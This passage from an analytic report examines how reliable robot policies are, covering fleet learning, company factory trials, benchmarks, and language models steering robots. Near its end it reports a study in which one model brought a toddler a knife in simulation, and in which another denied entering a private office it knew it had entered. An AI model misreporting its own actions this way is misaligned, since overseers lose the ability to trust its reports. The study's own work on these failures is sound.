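A company also has to put a thousand robots to work before they are reliable. If a person needs one minute to deal with each failure, the fleet takes up about 4 eight-hour shifts a day at 99.9 percent success, 42 at 99 percent and 417 at 90 percent. A company could plausibly pay for 42 attendants to look after a thousand robots, and their corrections would be training data. At 90 percent it would need nearly one attendant's shift for every two robots. Fleet learning is therefore much easier to pay for once other methods have brought a robot to about two nines, or where a robot can retry without help. (The next section covers companies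 that already train models on warehouse operating data.)

### What limits fleet learning

In RECAP, RL-100 and RL Token, a person judges whether an attempt succeeded. People can't do this for two million cycles a day, so software would have to detect the failures. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of successful cycles would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all 2,000 real failures, only one alarm in eleven would be correct. A detector that missed 10 percent of failures would label 200 of them a day as successes, and the policy would learn from those wrong labels.

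A factory can sometimes check the result reliably with a scale or a barcode reader. Other failures, such as a badly sealed box, may go unnoticed until the product reaches the customer. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes earlier work that built a success detector from a network's estimate of the steps remaining, much like RECAP's value function, so that a fleet could practice with little supervision. The paper's own experiments used up to 96 robots and no further expert corrections. Eliminating those corrections would remove another large labor cost.

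If the thousand robots are spread evenly across 100 sites, each site produces only 20 failures a day, and a problem caused by one site's packaging may never appear at the other 99. Pooling data can still help. The SOP paper suggests that using several robots gave better results partly because the policy could not adapt to the quirks of a single workstation.

Training a separate policy for each site avoids the mismatch but gives up much of the benefit of the fleet. Shi, Tang and colleagues point out that such updates take tens of minutes to hours, require considerable human effort and often need new settings for each task. Their alternative trains the network to use a memory of recent attempts and their outcomes, then leaves the network unchanged as that memory is updated. In simulation, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 51 to 63 percent, and from 53 to 61 percent on tasks absent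 from that training. These rates are too low to show whether such a memory would help a robot that already succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Updating a robot's policy can make it worse at tasks it already performed. In Amin and colleagues' box task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. A factory would have lost production in between. The SOP team leaves open how a shared policy can keep learning new skills without forgetting old ones.

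A company can test each update on a few robots first. Ten robots do 20,000 cycles a day, so an update that lowered success from 99.9 to 99.8 percent would cause about 40 failures a day instead of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. One robot would have about 4 failures instead of 2, which could easily be chance. At 99.99 percent, ten robots would need about ten days to detect a doubling of failures as clearly. Testing for that long conflicts with the fast updates that made SOP efficient, because a system that replaces its policy every few minutes never runs one version long enough to measure its reliability. A fleet near production reliability would probably have to learn continuously in the background and release new versions only after days of testing.

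## Company trials and robots at work in factories and warehouses

Most of the studies in the previous sections stopped after 50 or 100 trials of a task. Companies that sell robots have run some much longer tests, and a few have robots working for paying customers. These companies report higher success rates than most laboratories do, but usually give less detail about how they trained the robot and what they counted as a success.

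### GEN-1's success rates and streaks

In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0. The company pretrained it on more than half a million hours of data from people who wore low-cost recording devices while they worked with their hands. It then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data.

Generalist reports an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. Those averages match the three tasks for which the company published all three figures:

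| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Cut in failures from GEN-0 to GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | 50-fold |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 19-fold |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 38-fold |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% | 36-fold |

The company doesn't say how many trials these rates are based on. If each came from 99 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could be between about 95 percent and almost 100 percent.

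Generalist calls 99 percent a production-level success rate. GEN-1 is also fast, and at the same success rate a faster robot fails more often per hour. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. If it folded without pause and failed 1 percent of the time, it would fail every 20 minutes on average. The slower models would average almost an hour between failures at the same success rate.

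The company also published videos of long runs without human intervention, including one in which the robot sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour. For the other five tasks, Generalist counted repetitions, so the rule of three applies. The last column shows how many attempts a robot with a true success rate of 99 percent would need on average to produce an equally long streak of successes.

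| Task | Repetitions in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Attempts a 99% robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 140 |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 170 |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 650 |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 650 |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 7 billion |

The failure rates in the third column are valid only if the company chose the length of each run beforehand. If it filmed for days and published the best stretch, the first four streaks are about what a robot with a 99 percent success rate would produce.

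The block-packing run is much stronger evidence. Selective filming would not get 1,800 repetitions in a row out of a robot that fails once in a hundred. A robot that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time would need about 1.7 million attempts to produce such a streak. At 99.9 percent it would need about 5,000, which a company could collect in days. GEN-1 was therefore probably close to 99.9 percent reliable on this task, at least during the run. The streak only required that nobody intervene, so the robot could drop a block, pick it up and continue, which would mostly be acceptable in a factory.

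Generalist's best evidence of reliability comes from packing blocks, but the company published no GEN-0 result for that task, so the evidence can't show what produced the reliability. The same kind of test on the harder tasks would not take long, since folding 3,000 boxes takes about ten hours and packing 3,000 phones takes about 13.

### How much of the gain came from data

GEN-0 learned from over 270,000 hours of data and GEN-1 from over 500,000, about 1.85 times as much. Over the same five months the average failure rate fell from 36 to 1 percent. If the additional data alone were responsible, the scaling exponent would have to satisfy

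1.85^α = 36, so α = log 36 / log 1.85 ≈ 5.8.

The pretraining experiments in an earlier section gave exponents between 0.08 and 0.30. With an exponent of 0.3, the extra data would have lowered the failure rate from 36 percent to 30 percent. The parcel-handling policy improved with an exponent of 2.5 or more, but it learned from demonstrations of the same task it was tested on.

A power law might be the wrong description here. If failures come from placement errors that follow a bell curve, a modest gain in accuracy can eliminate most failures. But going from 64 to 99 percent success with less than twice the data would still require the typical error to shrink by almost two thirds. The error would have to shrink by a larger factor than the data grew, which would also be extraordinary.

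The company's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Pretraining GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data lowered the average failure rate from 81 percent, with no pretraining, to 36 percent, a factor of 2.25. It would be surprising if the next 230,000 hours lowered it by a factor of 36.

Other changes must therefore account for most of the improvement. Generalist lists better pretraining methods, new post-training techniques, reinforcement learning from the robot's own experience, several forms of human guidance, and new ways of running the model while the robot moves. It also used more computing power. The company says it is more accurate to call GEN-1 a system than a model.

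Generalist reports that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data. If α for task data is 0.5, that tenfold difference would cut failures by a factor of 3.2, from 36 to about 11 percent. Another 11-fold cut would then have to come from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning could plausibly account for it, since it removed most of the remaining failures in the last stage of RL-100, but RL-100 used far more robot data per task than GEN-1. Generalist published no experiment that adds the changes one at a time, so this division of the improvement is a guess.

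The result is still impressive, since three different tasks went from unusable to two nines of reliability (99%) in five months, with an hour of robot data each. But it gives little basis for predicting the effect of the next doubling of pretraining data alone, because more than the data changed between the two models. Attributing the whole improvement to data would give a far too optimistic forecast, in which each further nine took only one and a half times as much data.

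Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached a 99 percent success rate, and that some tasks would need a higher rate or more speed to be useful. It says "several" tasks exceeded 99 percent but not how many it attempted, so the published tasks may be the ones that went best.

Generalist is also ambivalent about what it calls improvisation. When something bumped a washer out of position in the robot's grip during car-part kitting, the robot could set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into its slot to turn it, or use its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries are well outside the training data. Robots need them for the rare situations that cause most of the remaining failures once reliability is high. But nobody specified or checked these movements, and the company acknowledges that they can be a liability. A plant may prefer a robot that stops and asks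 for help to one that invents a way to force a washer into place.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at two Mercedes-Benz plants

The most prominent recent factory trial used a Google DeepMind model, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduces as the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

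Those increases are relative. A success rate that doubles must have started at 50 percent or below, and one that rises by 30 percent must have started at 77 percent or below. The gains therefore come from the part of the curve where robots still fail often. A Chinese press account, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists results for single tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
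|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

This is rapid progress in the robot's basic ability to do the tasks. But only one of the seven is above 95 percent, and a single model generation improved the other six by 40 to 93 points, so there is no common trend to extrapolate to 99.9 percent.

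The choice of hand probably also matters. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of Gemini Robotics succeeded in 32 to 92 percent of attempts with five-fingered hands and 74 to 90 percent with two-fingered grippers. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives factories that value reliability over versatility a reason to choose the simpler gripper.

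The factory trial used Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The task was kitting, or collecting the parts for each car in the order the cars come down the line. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and put them into the matching trays. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

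凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or what cycle time the line required. A 96 percent success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, in which case the true rate could be as low as 80 percent. If it came from 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate would probably be between about 95 and 97 percent. Without the cycle time, outsiders cannot tell whether the robot kept up with the line.

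How reliable the robot is also depends on whether the 96 percent counts single brackets or whole trays. If it counts brackets and a tray holds ten, only about two thirds of trays would be complete. If 96 percent of ten-bracket trays are complete, each bracket goes in correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the robot's performance rose significantly after a few weeks of post-training and fell only slightly when it moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. However, even a small drop in the success rate, such as from 98 to 96 percent, would double the failures. The gain from post-training fits the pretraining studies, in which training on the task itself did the most to raise success in familiar conditions.

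Going from 96 to 99.9 percent success would take a 40-fold cut in failures. That would require 40 times as much task data if α = 1, and 1,600 times as much if α = 0.5. Extending a few weeks of post-training even 40-fold would take years with the same staff and equipment. Practice looks like the more realistic route, since a robot that could halve its failures with every round, as Physical Intelligence's models roughly did in their first rounds, would need five or six rounds.

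DeepMind is also trying to speed up the work around robot training with its general model, Gemini 4 Argon. The model builds simulated copies of real scenes from camera images and generates thousands of practice attempts in them. It also analyzes video of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. This could greatly reduce the work of diagnosing failures, which is part of Karpathy's march of nines, but the robot would still have to run long enough for those failures to occur.

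Gasgoo describes the Mercedes-Benz project as a proof of concept, so DeepMind's 96 percent is better evidence that a general model can learn a real factory job in weeks than that it can keep doing the job reliably.

### Connectors and parcels

The Chinese battery maker CATL claims a higher figure, 99 percent reliability at human speed, for humanoid robots it has deployed to insert connectors into battery packs, according to Rivière and Denain. This task sounds harder because the connectors sit on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. The same report cites a study in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 percent success but took 27 seconds for each.

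CATL's robots plug in battery-pack connectors on a production line, so their errors affect production, unlike errors in a laboratory test. At a 99 percent success rate per connector, only about 90 percent of packs with ten connectors would be fully connected, and the line would depend on a later check to find the rest. An electrical test could probably catch an open connection cheaply, which may partly explain why the task suits an imperfect robot.

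Figure AI tested its humanoid on parcels in an uncut one-hour video that Rivière and Denain describe. The robot picked up boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags, turned them so that a scanner could read the barcode, and moved them between conveyor belts. It flattened the plastic bags first. The company claimed 95 percent accuracy. The robot sometimes struggled but recovered without getting stuck for long, so failures on individual parcels were far more common than serious stoppages.

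That may be acceptable where a parcel with a hidden barcode can go around again. The bigger problem was speed. The robot took about four times as long as an average worker, so working 20 hours a day, it would do five hours of a person's work. Rivière and Denain considered the robot reliable enough for some real use, but they knew of no deployment and classified the task as validated only in the laboratory.

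### Warehouse picking

Robots that choose their own movements already handle varied objects in production, mainly when picking items in warehouses. Rivière and Denain's report describes two systems. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and soft packages, such as bags of sweets, at close to human speed. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from shipping containers onto a conveyor, apparently faster than people. Stretch is on general sale at an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, while Vulcan was still officially in a test phase a year before the report.

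Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such deployments are over 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. These figures are expert judgments with no published count of picks to support them, and robots at 99 percent would fail ten times as often as robots at 99.9 percent. Even the lower estimate counts for more than a 99 percent score on 100 laboratory trials, because it describes machines that handle customers' goods all day.

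These deployments provide much less evidence about robot foundation models. Rivière and Denain note that the jobs robots do commercially are the simpler ones, where purpose-built systems already work well. A company designing a machine to unload boxes can choose the gripper, cameras and lighting to suit boxes. Most of the models in the earlier sections had to learn many tasks with general-purpose hardware.

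### What Ambi's fleet data added

Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, has come closest to testing directly whether production data improves a working fleet. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg explain in *PRIME-1* that the company first trained its robots in simulation to avoid collecting real data. It deployed more than 80 machines trained this way, and by January 2025 they had worked for over 200,000 hours and recorded more than a billion images.

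So the fleet came before the data, and the robots were already reliable enough to win customers before PRIME-1 existed. The new model could only improve on that reliability.

Ambi pretrained PRIME-1 on 20 million of the images, taken in pairs by two cameras. The model learned to reconstruct one camera's image from the other's, a task that needs no human labels. The company then fine-tuned it for two jobs.

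The first was judging distance. An item's position in the left image differs from its position in the right image by some number of pixels d, called the disparity. Its distance is

Z = f · B / d,

where B is the distance between the cameras and f is their focal length in pixels. A small error in d causes an error in Z of about Z² / (f · B) times its size. With cameras 10 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, being one pixel off moves an item at one metre by about 1 cm, enough to make a suction cup miss its seal. PRIME-1's average disparity error was 19 percent lower than that of the best earlier model, which had been in production for over six months.

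The second job was choosing where to grip. The network estimates how likely a suction grip at each point is to succeed. PRIME-1's estimates were 16 percent closer to the actual success probabilities than the previous production model's.

Neither figure is a success rate, and Ambi did not publish one. How much a 19 percent gain in depth accuracy would raise the success rate depends on why picks fail. If a robot succeeds on 99 percent of picks and every failure comes from a depth error that follows a bell curve, the improvement would raise success to about 99.85 percent, a gain of 0.8 of a nine. If the failure rate instead fell by the same 19 percent, success would rise to 99.2 percent, a gain of 0.1 of a nine. If the failures came from torn bags or from two parcels stuck together, better depth estimates might not help at all.

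Satish and colleagues also trained the model on increasing amounts of production data. Its error in judging distance kept falling, and they saw no significant levelling off. The curve plots this error, so it has the same weakness as the validation-error curves in the pretraining section. However, error in judging distance is closer to the cause of at least some failed picks than an error averaged over whole movements.

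They had used only about 10 percent of their data because of the cost of computing. Using all of it, a tenfold increase, would halve the failures if α were 0.3. Adding a full nine of reliability, meaning a tenth as many failures, would require an α of 1.

The source of the data mattered. When Ambi pretrained on public image collections instead of its own, the test error was 23 percent higher. Differences in the size of the collections could explain some of that gap, but the result fits the earlier finding that pretrained models did better on the kinds of robot they had learned from. A company with a fleet at work therefore has an advantage over competitors that rely on public data.

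The 200,000 hours of experience are enough to include very rare events. At 30 seconds per pick, they amount to 24 million picks, so a problem that affects one parcel in a million would have come up about 24 times. But pretraining on images gives those 24 parcels no special weight, and they would have little effect on the average error. Finding them and training on them specifically would take separate work.

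### Simple tasks, controlled surroundings and human help

Warehouse picking is varied in that the robot handles thousands of kinds of object, but it is forgiving in most other respects. The robot repeats the same short movement, and a book dropped into a container can land almost anywhere. In the simulated peg task, a looser fit greatly reduced the data needed, so a task with a tolerance of several centimetres may need much less data to reach the same reliability.

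A robot can also try again after a failed grip. If each try failed 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, a robot with three tries would give up on only one item in 8,000, a success rate of almost 99.99 percent. In reality the gain is smaller, because a bag that slips once is likely to slip again. Assembly offers fewer chances to retry, because a badly inserted clip may be bent or stuck, while a missed pick usually leaves the item where it was.

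The companies also control the robots' surroundings. Vulcan works in an area without people and can hardly move from its place. Stretch unloads on its own, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. These restrictions remove many of the situations in which a robot could fail, and they require no training data, only a fence or a few minutes of someone's time.

Vulcan calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. Suppose 3 percent of items are hard, and the robot fails on 30 percent of those but on only one in a thousand ordinary items. Its success rate then depends on how well it recognises hard items before touching them, so that a person can handle them instead.

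| Hard items the robot recognises | Items passed to a person | Success on items it attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.0% |
| Nine in ten | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| All | 3.0% | 99.9% |

In this example, the robot's reliability improves by almost a full nine even though it gets no better at picking. People step in more often, for 3 items in 100 instead of 1, but each time they deal with an item waiting in its place rather than a spill or a stopped belt. If each robot handles 120 items an hour and each call for help takes one minute, one attendant could serve about 16 robots, and a plant would gladly pay for that. But a reported reliability of 99.9 percent could then describe a robot that handles only 97 percent of items without help, and the interview estimates don't specify whether a call for help counts as a failure.

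It is hard to say how much of the remaining reliability comes from data. Ambi's history suggests that a narrow task, suitable hardware and simulated training were enough to start a business, and that production data then made a good system somewhat better. Training the same picking robot on 1, 10 and 100 percent of a fleet's data and counting failed picks would settle much of the question. Ambi has everything needed to run this experiment, and the result would be more useful than another curve of image errors.

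Companies now plan to use humanoids in the same warehouses, where the robots would have fewer of these advantages. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, if trials succeed. GXO would get the robots as a service instead of buying them.

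A thousand robots with the 96 percent success rate of the Mercedes-Benz trial would need about 167 eight-hour shifts of human help a day, or one shift for every six robots. This assumes that they work at the same pace as the fleet in the previous section and that each failure takes one minute of help.

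## Independent benchmarks and language models that control robots

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from companies that sell the robots or the models. Robocurve, a start-up that builds independent robot benchmarks, complains in its Y Combinator profile that laboratories evaluate in-house, so nobody knows how good anyone else is. Robocurve has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Mercedes-Benz trial illustrates the problem because its number of attempts is undisclosed. Benchmarks with fixed tasks and published scoring rules remove some of the doubt, but a model can master a benchmark's particular scenes without becoming reliable anywhere else.

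### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, is a standard test for VLAs, and the best models score close to the maximum. Kadam and Parsa report that a new fine-tuning recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, raised the average success rate of an open model called OpenVLA from 76.5 to 97.1 percent, an eightfold cut in failures. The recipe makes the model produce a whole chunk of continuous movements at once instead of generating each movement as a series of discrete tokens. It also made the model 26 times faster at generating actions.

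LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO test the same skills after changing such things as the objects' positions, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Two newer systems described earlier hold up much better, but they still lose most of their reliability:

| System | Failures on LIBERO | Failures on altered tasks | Increase |
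|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' world-action model | 0.8% | 7.4% | 9-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra with software tools | 0.1% | 7.6% | 76-fold |

The first system fails eight times as often as the second on the standard tasks, but about as often on the altered ones. The difference in their LIBERO scores therefore does not show which would cope better with a moved camera. The standard score is still relevant in a factory with fixed cameras, but only while everything stays where it was during training.

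RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks, leaves much more room for improvement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* set a record there in July 2026. Xiaomi reports a success rate of 57.6 percent in the body of the paper and 57.4 percent in the abstract, against a previous best of 46.6 percent. The gain is large for one model, but it removed only about a fifth of the failures, or a tenth of a nine of reliability. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the same model raised the best average score from 13.07 to 20.07.

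### Two figures credited to the AI Index

Two figures circulating in the press seem to show an even larger drop. According to RFID世界网's *马斯克：机器人成功率仅12.4%* (2026), humanoid robots succeed at 89.4 percent of tasks in standardised laboratory settings but at only 12.4 percent of basic chores in real homes. The article credits both figures to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The article's headline attributes the lower figure to Elon Musk, but the text does not.

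The 12.4 percent probably comes from a simulation, not from a humanoid in a real home. Wizwand's leaderboard *Robot Learning on BEHAVIOR 2025 (private)* lists the same success rate for the top entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition in simulated household activities. The entry came from Robot Learning Collective in December 2025. The next two teams scored 11.4 and 10.8 percent. These rates count only activities that the robot finished completely. With partial credit, the top entry scored 26 percent.

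RFID世界网 doesn't identify the robots or tasks behind the 89.4 percent figure. Unless both figures come from similar robots doing similar work, the gap between them can't show how much reliability a robot loses outside the laboratory. Tests of the same policy under both familiar and altered conditions, such as the plug with a tighter socket, are better evidence.

### Robots that repeat the same job

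Tommoro Robotics' early policies deteriorated when they ran repeatedly, and the company thinks the training data is a likely cause. A normal demonstration starts from a tidy scene and stops at success, so it never shows the robot starting a cycle from where the previous one ended, perhaps with a container left slightly crooked.

For *Habilis-β*, the company therefore recorded about ten hours of what it calls cyclic data, in which operators repeatedly did the job without resetting anything. It first pretrained the model on "play" data, in which people steer a robot without a set task. Play data contains many of the regrasps and small corrections that tidy demonstrations lack.

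Tommoro then ran the model and π0.5 for an hour at a time. The last column follows from the company's figures.

| Test | Model | Success rate | Tasks completed per hour | Time between interventions | Tasks completed per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Habilis-β | 78.5% | 573 | 39 seconds | 6.2 |
| Simulation | π0.5 | 47.8% | 121 | 31 seconds | 1.0 |
| Real humanoid | Habilis-β | 82.7% | 124 | 137 seconds | 4.7 |
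| Real humanoid | π0.5 | 19.6% | 19 | 46 seconds | 0.2 |

In simulation, π0.5 and Habilis-β have similar times between interventions, but their tasks per intervention differ sixfold because the faster model attempts many more tasks per minute. The comparison also partly measures speed, since a cycle that exceeds its time limit counts as an intervention. On the real robot, π0.5 started a cycle about every 37 seconds and Habilis-β about every 24, so π0.5 may have been able to complete some of its failed tasks with more time.

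Even the better model is far from production reliability. It needed help about once every six cycles, while the BMW job described earlier would allow roughly one intervention in 4,000 cycles, about 700 times fewer. Cyclic recordings cost no more than ordinary ones, though, so any company that plans to run a robot continuously could collect them.

### How a language model controls a robot

All the robots above run policies trained on robot data. In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models began to beat such policies on several benchmarks.

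Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the use of language models to control robots back to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps ("obtain a rag"), and separate software, which turned out to be the harder part, carried out each step. A year later, Google trained RT-2, a language model with vision, on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce gripper positions itself. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), and its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

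GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can specify exact gripper positions. It uses camera images to choose the gripper's next position, sends the command, then checks new images. It can also write a program that locates objects and calculates the movements, then run and revise it. It was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of dedicated robot models such as π0.5.

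Language models seem to control robots better when they choose the movements directly. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, compared several control methods on a two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it chose movements from what it saw, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When Astra could only pick from a list of ready-made motions described in words, it succeeded 25 percent of the time, even on the easier test. Each attempt under direct control cost about $5.

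The main drawback is speed. Williams notes that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that such models will not take over robotics, because they react poorly to sudden changes and are too large to run on the robot itself. A robot that loses its internet connection would still need a small local model. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement.

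The two kinds of model can also be combined. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which Astra and π0.5 shared control of a gripper and succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on part of RoboDojo.

### Playground's index

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each model. The company rates policies much as chess federations rate players. If one policy is Δ points ahead of another, its odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark are

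10^(Δ/400) to 1.

π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has 2,051, which gives it odds of about 100 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, ranks second, so both models stand above every dedicated robot model. The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Dedicated robot models are also improving, but only at the slower rate.

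These odds measure how likely one policy is to beat another, not how often either finishes its tasks. A policy that finishes 20 percent of tasks can beat one that finishes 10 percent as often as a policy that finishes 99.9 percent beats one that finishes 99 percent.

Playground also publishes the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time, which is closer to a measure of reliability. Across five benchmarks that it has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Many tasks have therefore gone from unreliable to workable very quickly. But 80 percent is less than one nine (90 percent), and a task counts the same whether the robot fails once in five attempts or once in a thousand.

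On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model fully finishes about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. These figures seem to include failed attempts, because Playground projects that fewer failures alone will cut the time and cost about tenfold in a year. If so, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs $11.50. Even if the robot never failed, it would complete 20 tasks an hour and use $230 worth of tokens, while a production line with a 30-second cycle needs 120 tasks an hour.

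### Shirts, dishes and whole jobs

Other tests from November 2026 count complete successes, so they show more clearly how far the leading language models are from a factory's requirements.

XDOF, a company that supplies robot infrastructure, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 on real two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), six identical workstations run 16 tasks 30 times each, for a total of 480 trials, and people label each collision and failed grasp. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

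With 480 trials the margin of error is only about 4 points, so the improvement is real. But it is small: the failure rate fell from 80.4 to 58.8 percent, which is 0.14 of a nine. GPT-6 Astra, which failed four times in five here, averaged 99.9 percent success on LIBERO with the help of software tools.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practices a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The model's weights do not change, much as in the memory method that Shi, Tang and colleagues tried with π0.5.

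GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, but it attempted each task only ten times, so even these may be far from production reliability. In 90 attempts across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

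The models did well on tasks where the main difficulty was working out an answer or where the target was rigid, and badly with cloth and awkwardly shaped dishes. Anthropic got similarly mixed results when it tested its own models. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic concluded that the models could not yet control a humanoid without a pretrained policy underneath. "On a good run", a model could pick up a plate and set it on a stove.

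Whole jobs are harder still. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) presents Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that launched on November 28. It takes tasks from O*NET, the American database of occupations, and simulates workplaces such as a coffee bar and a shop checkout. The model gets about as much information as a new employee and no step-by-step instructions. In the first round, nine models attempted 16 complete jobs, once each.

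When the models controlled two free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 finished two and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. When they controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot, with real limits on how its joints move, all 144 attempts failed, so the average success rate across these jobs was probably below about 2 percent.

The order of the models differs from Playground's ranking, but the difference between five successes and one in 16 attempts could be chance. Fable did work differently from the others, using 38 percent of its tool requests to write code and handle files, for instance to make camera images clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra and two Chinese models used 83 to 87 percent of theirs for movement commands and none for code. Fable's method was slow, taking about five hours per job.

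The designers also tested 80 separate steps, each starting from a correct situation. Opus 5.5 succeeded at 39 of them but completed only two full jobs. If each of five steps succeeds 49 percent of the time, all five succeed about 3 percent of the time. In a full job, each step also starts from the state the previous one left, so loosely pressed coffee grounds or a cup slightly out of place can make a later step fail. Tommoro found that errors also carry over from one cycle to the next.

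Simulation gives some indication of how well real robots will perform, but it somewhat overstates their success. The designers had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, adjusted them in simulation, and ran the same programs on a real robot. The robot succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation.

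### Misreading the scene

A robot controlled by a language model can also carry out the model's commands exactly and still do the wrong thing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

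The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 30 percent figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home. The comparison between the two formats is more informative because it shows that a model can handle a situation safely when it is described in words, but misjudge the same situation when it has to identify what is there from its sensors. Text tests of a model's knowledge and judgment therefore overestimate how reliably it will act on them.

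Errors of this kind are awkward for a production line because the robot's movement looks normal. A robot may detect that it has fumbled a part and try again, but if it mistakes one part for another, it will put the part in the wrong tray.

In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. This was more a failure of honesty than of perception, but either is a reason not to let a fleet's robots grade their own work. Robots' Last Exam uses separate software to grade attempts.

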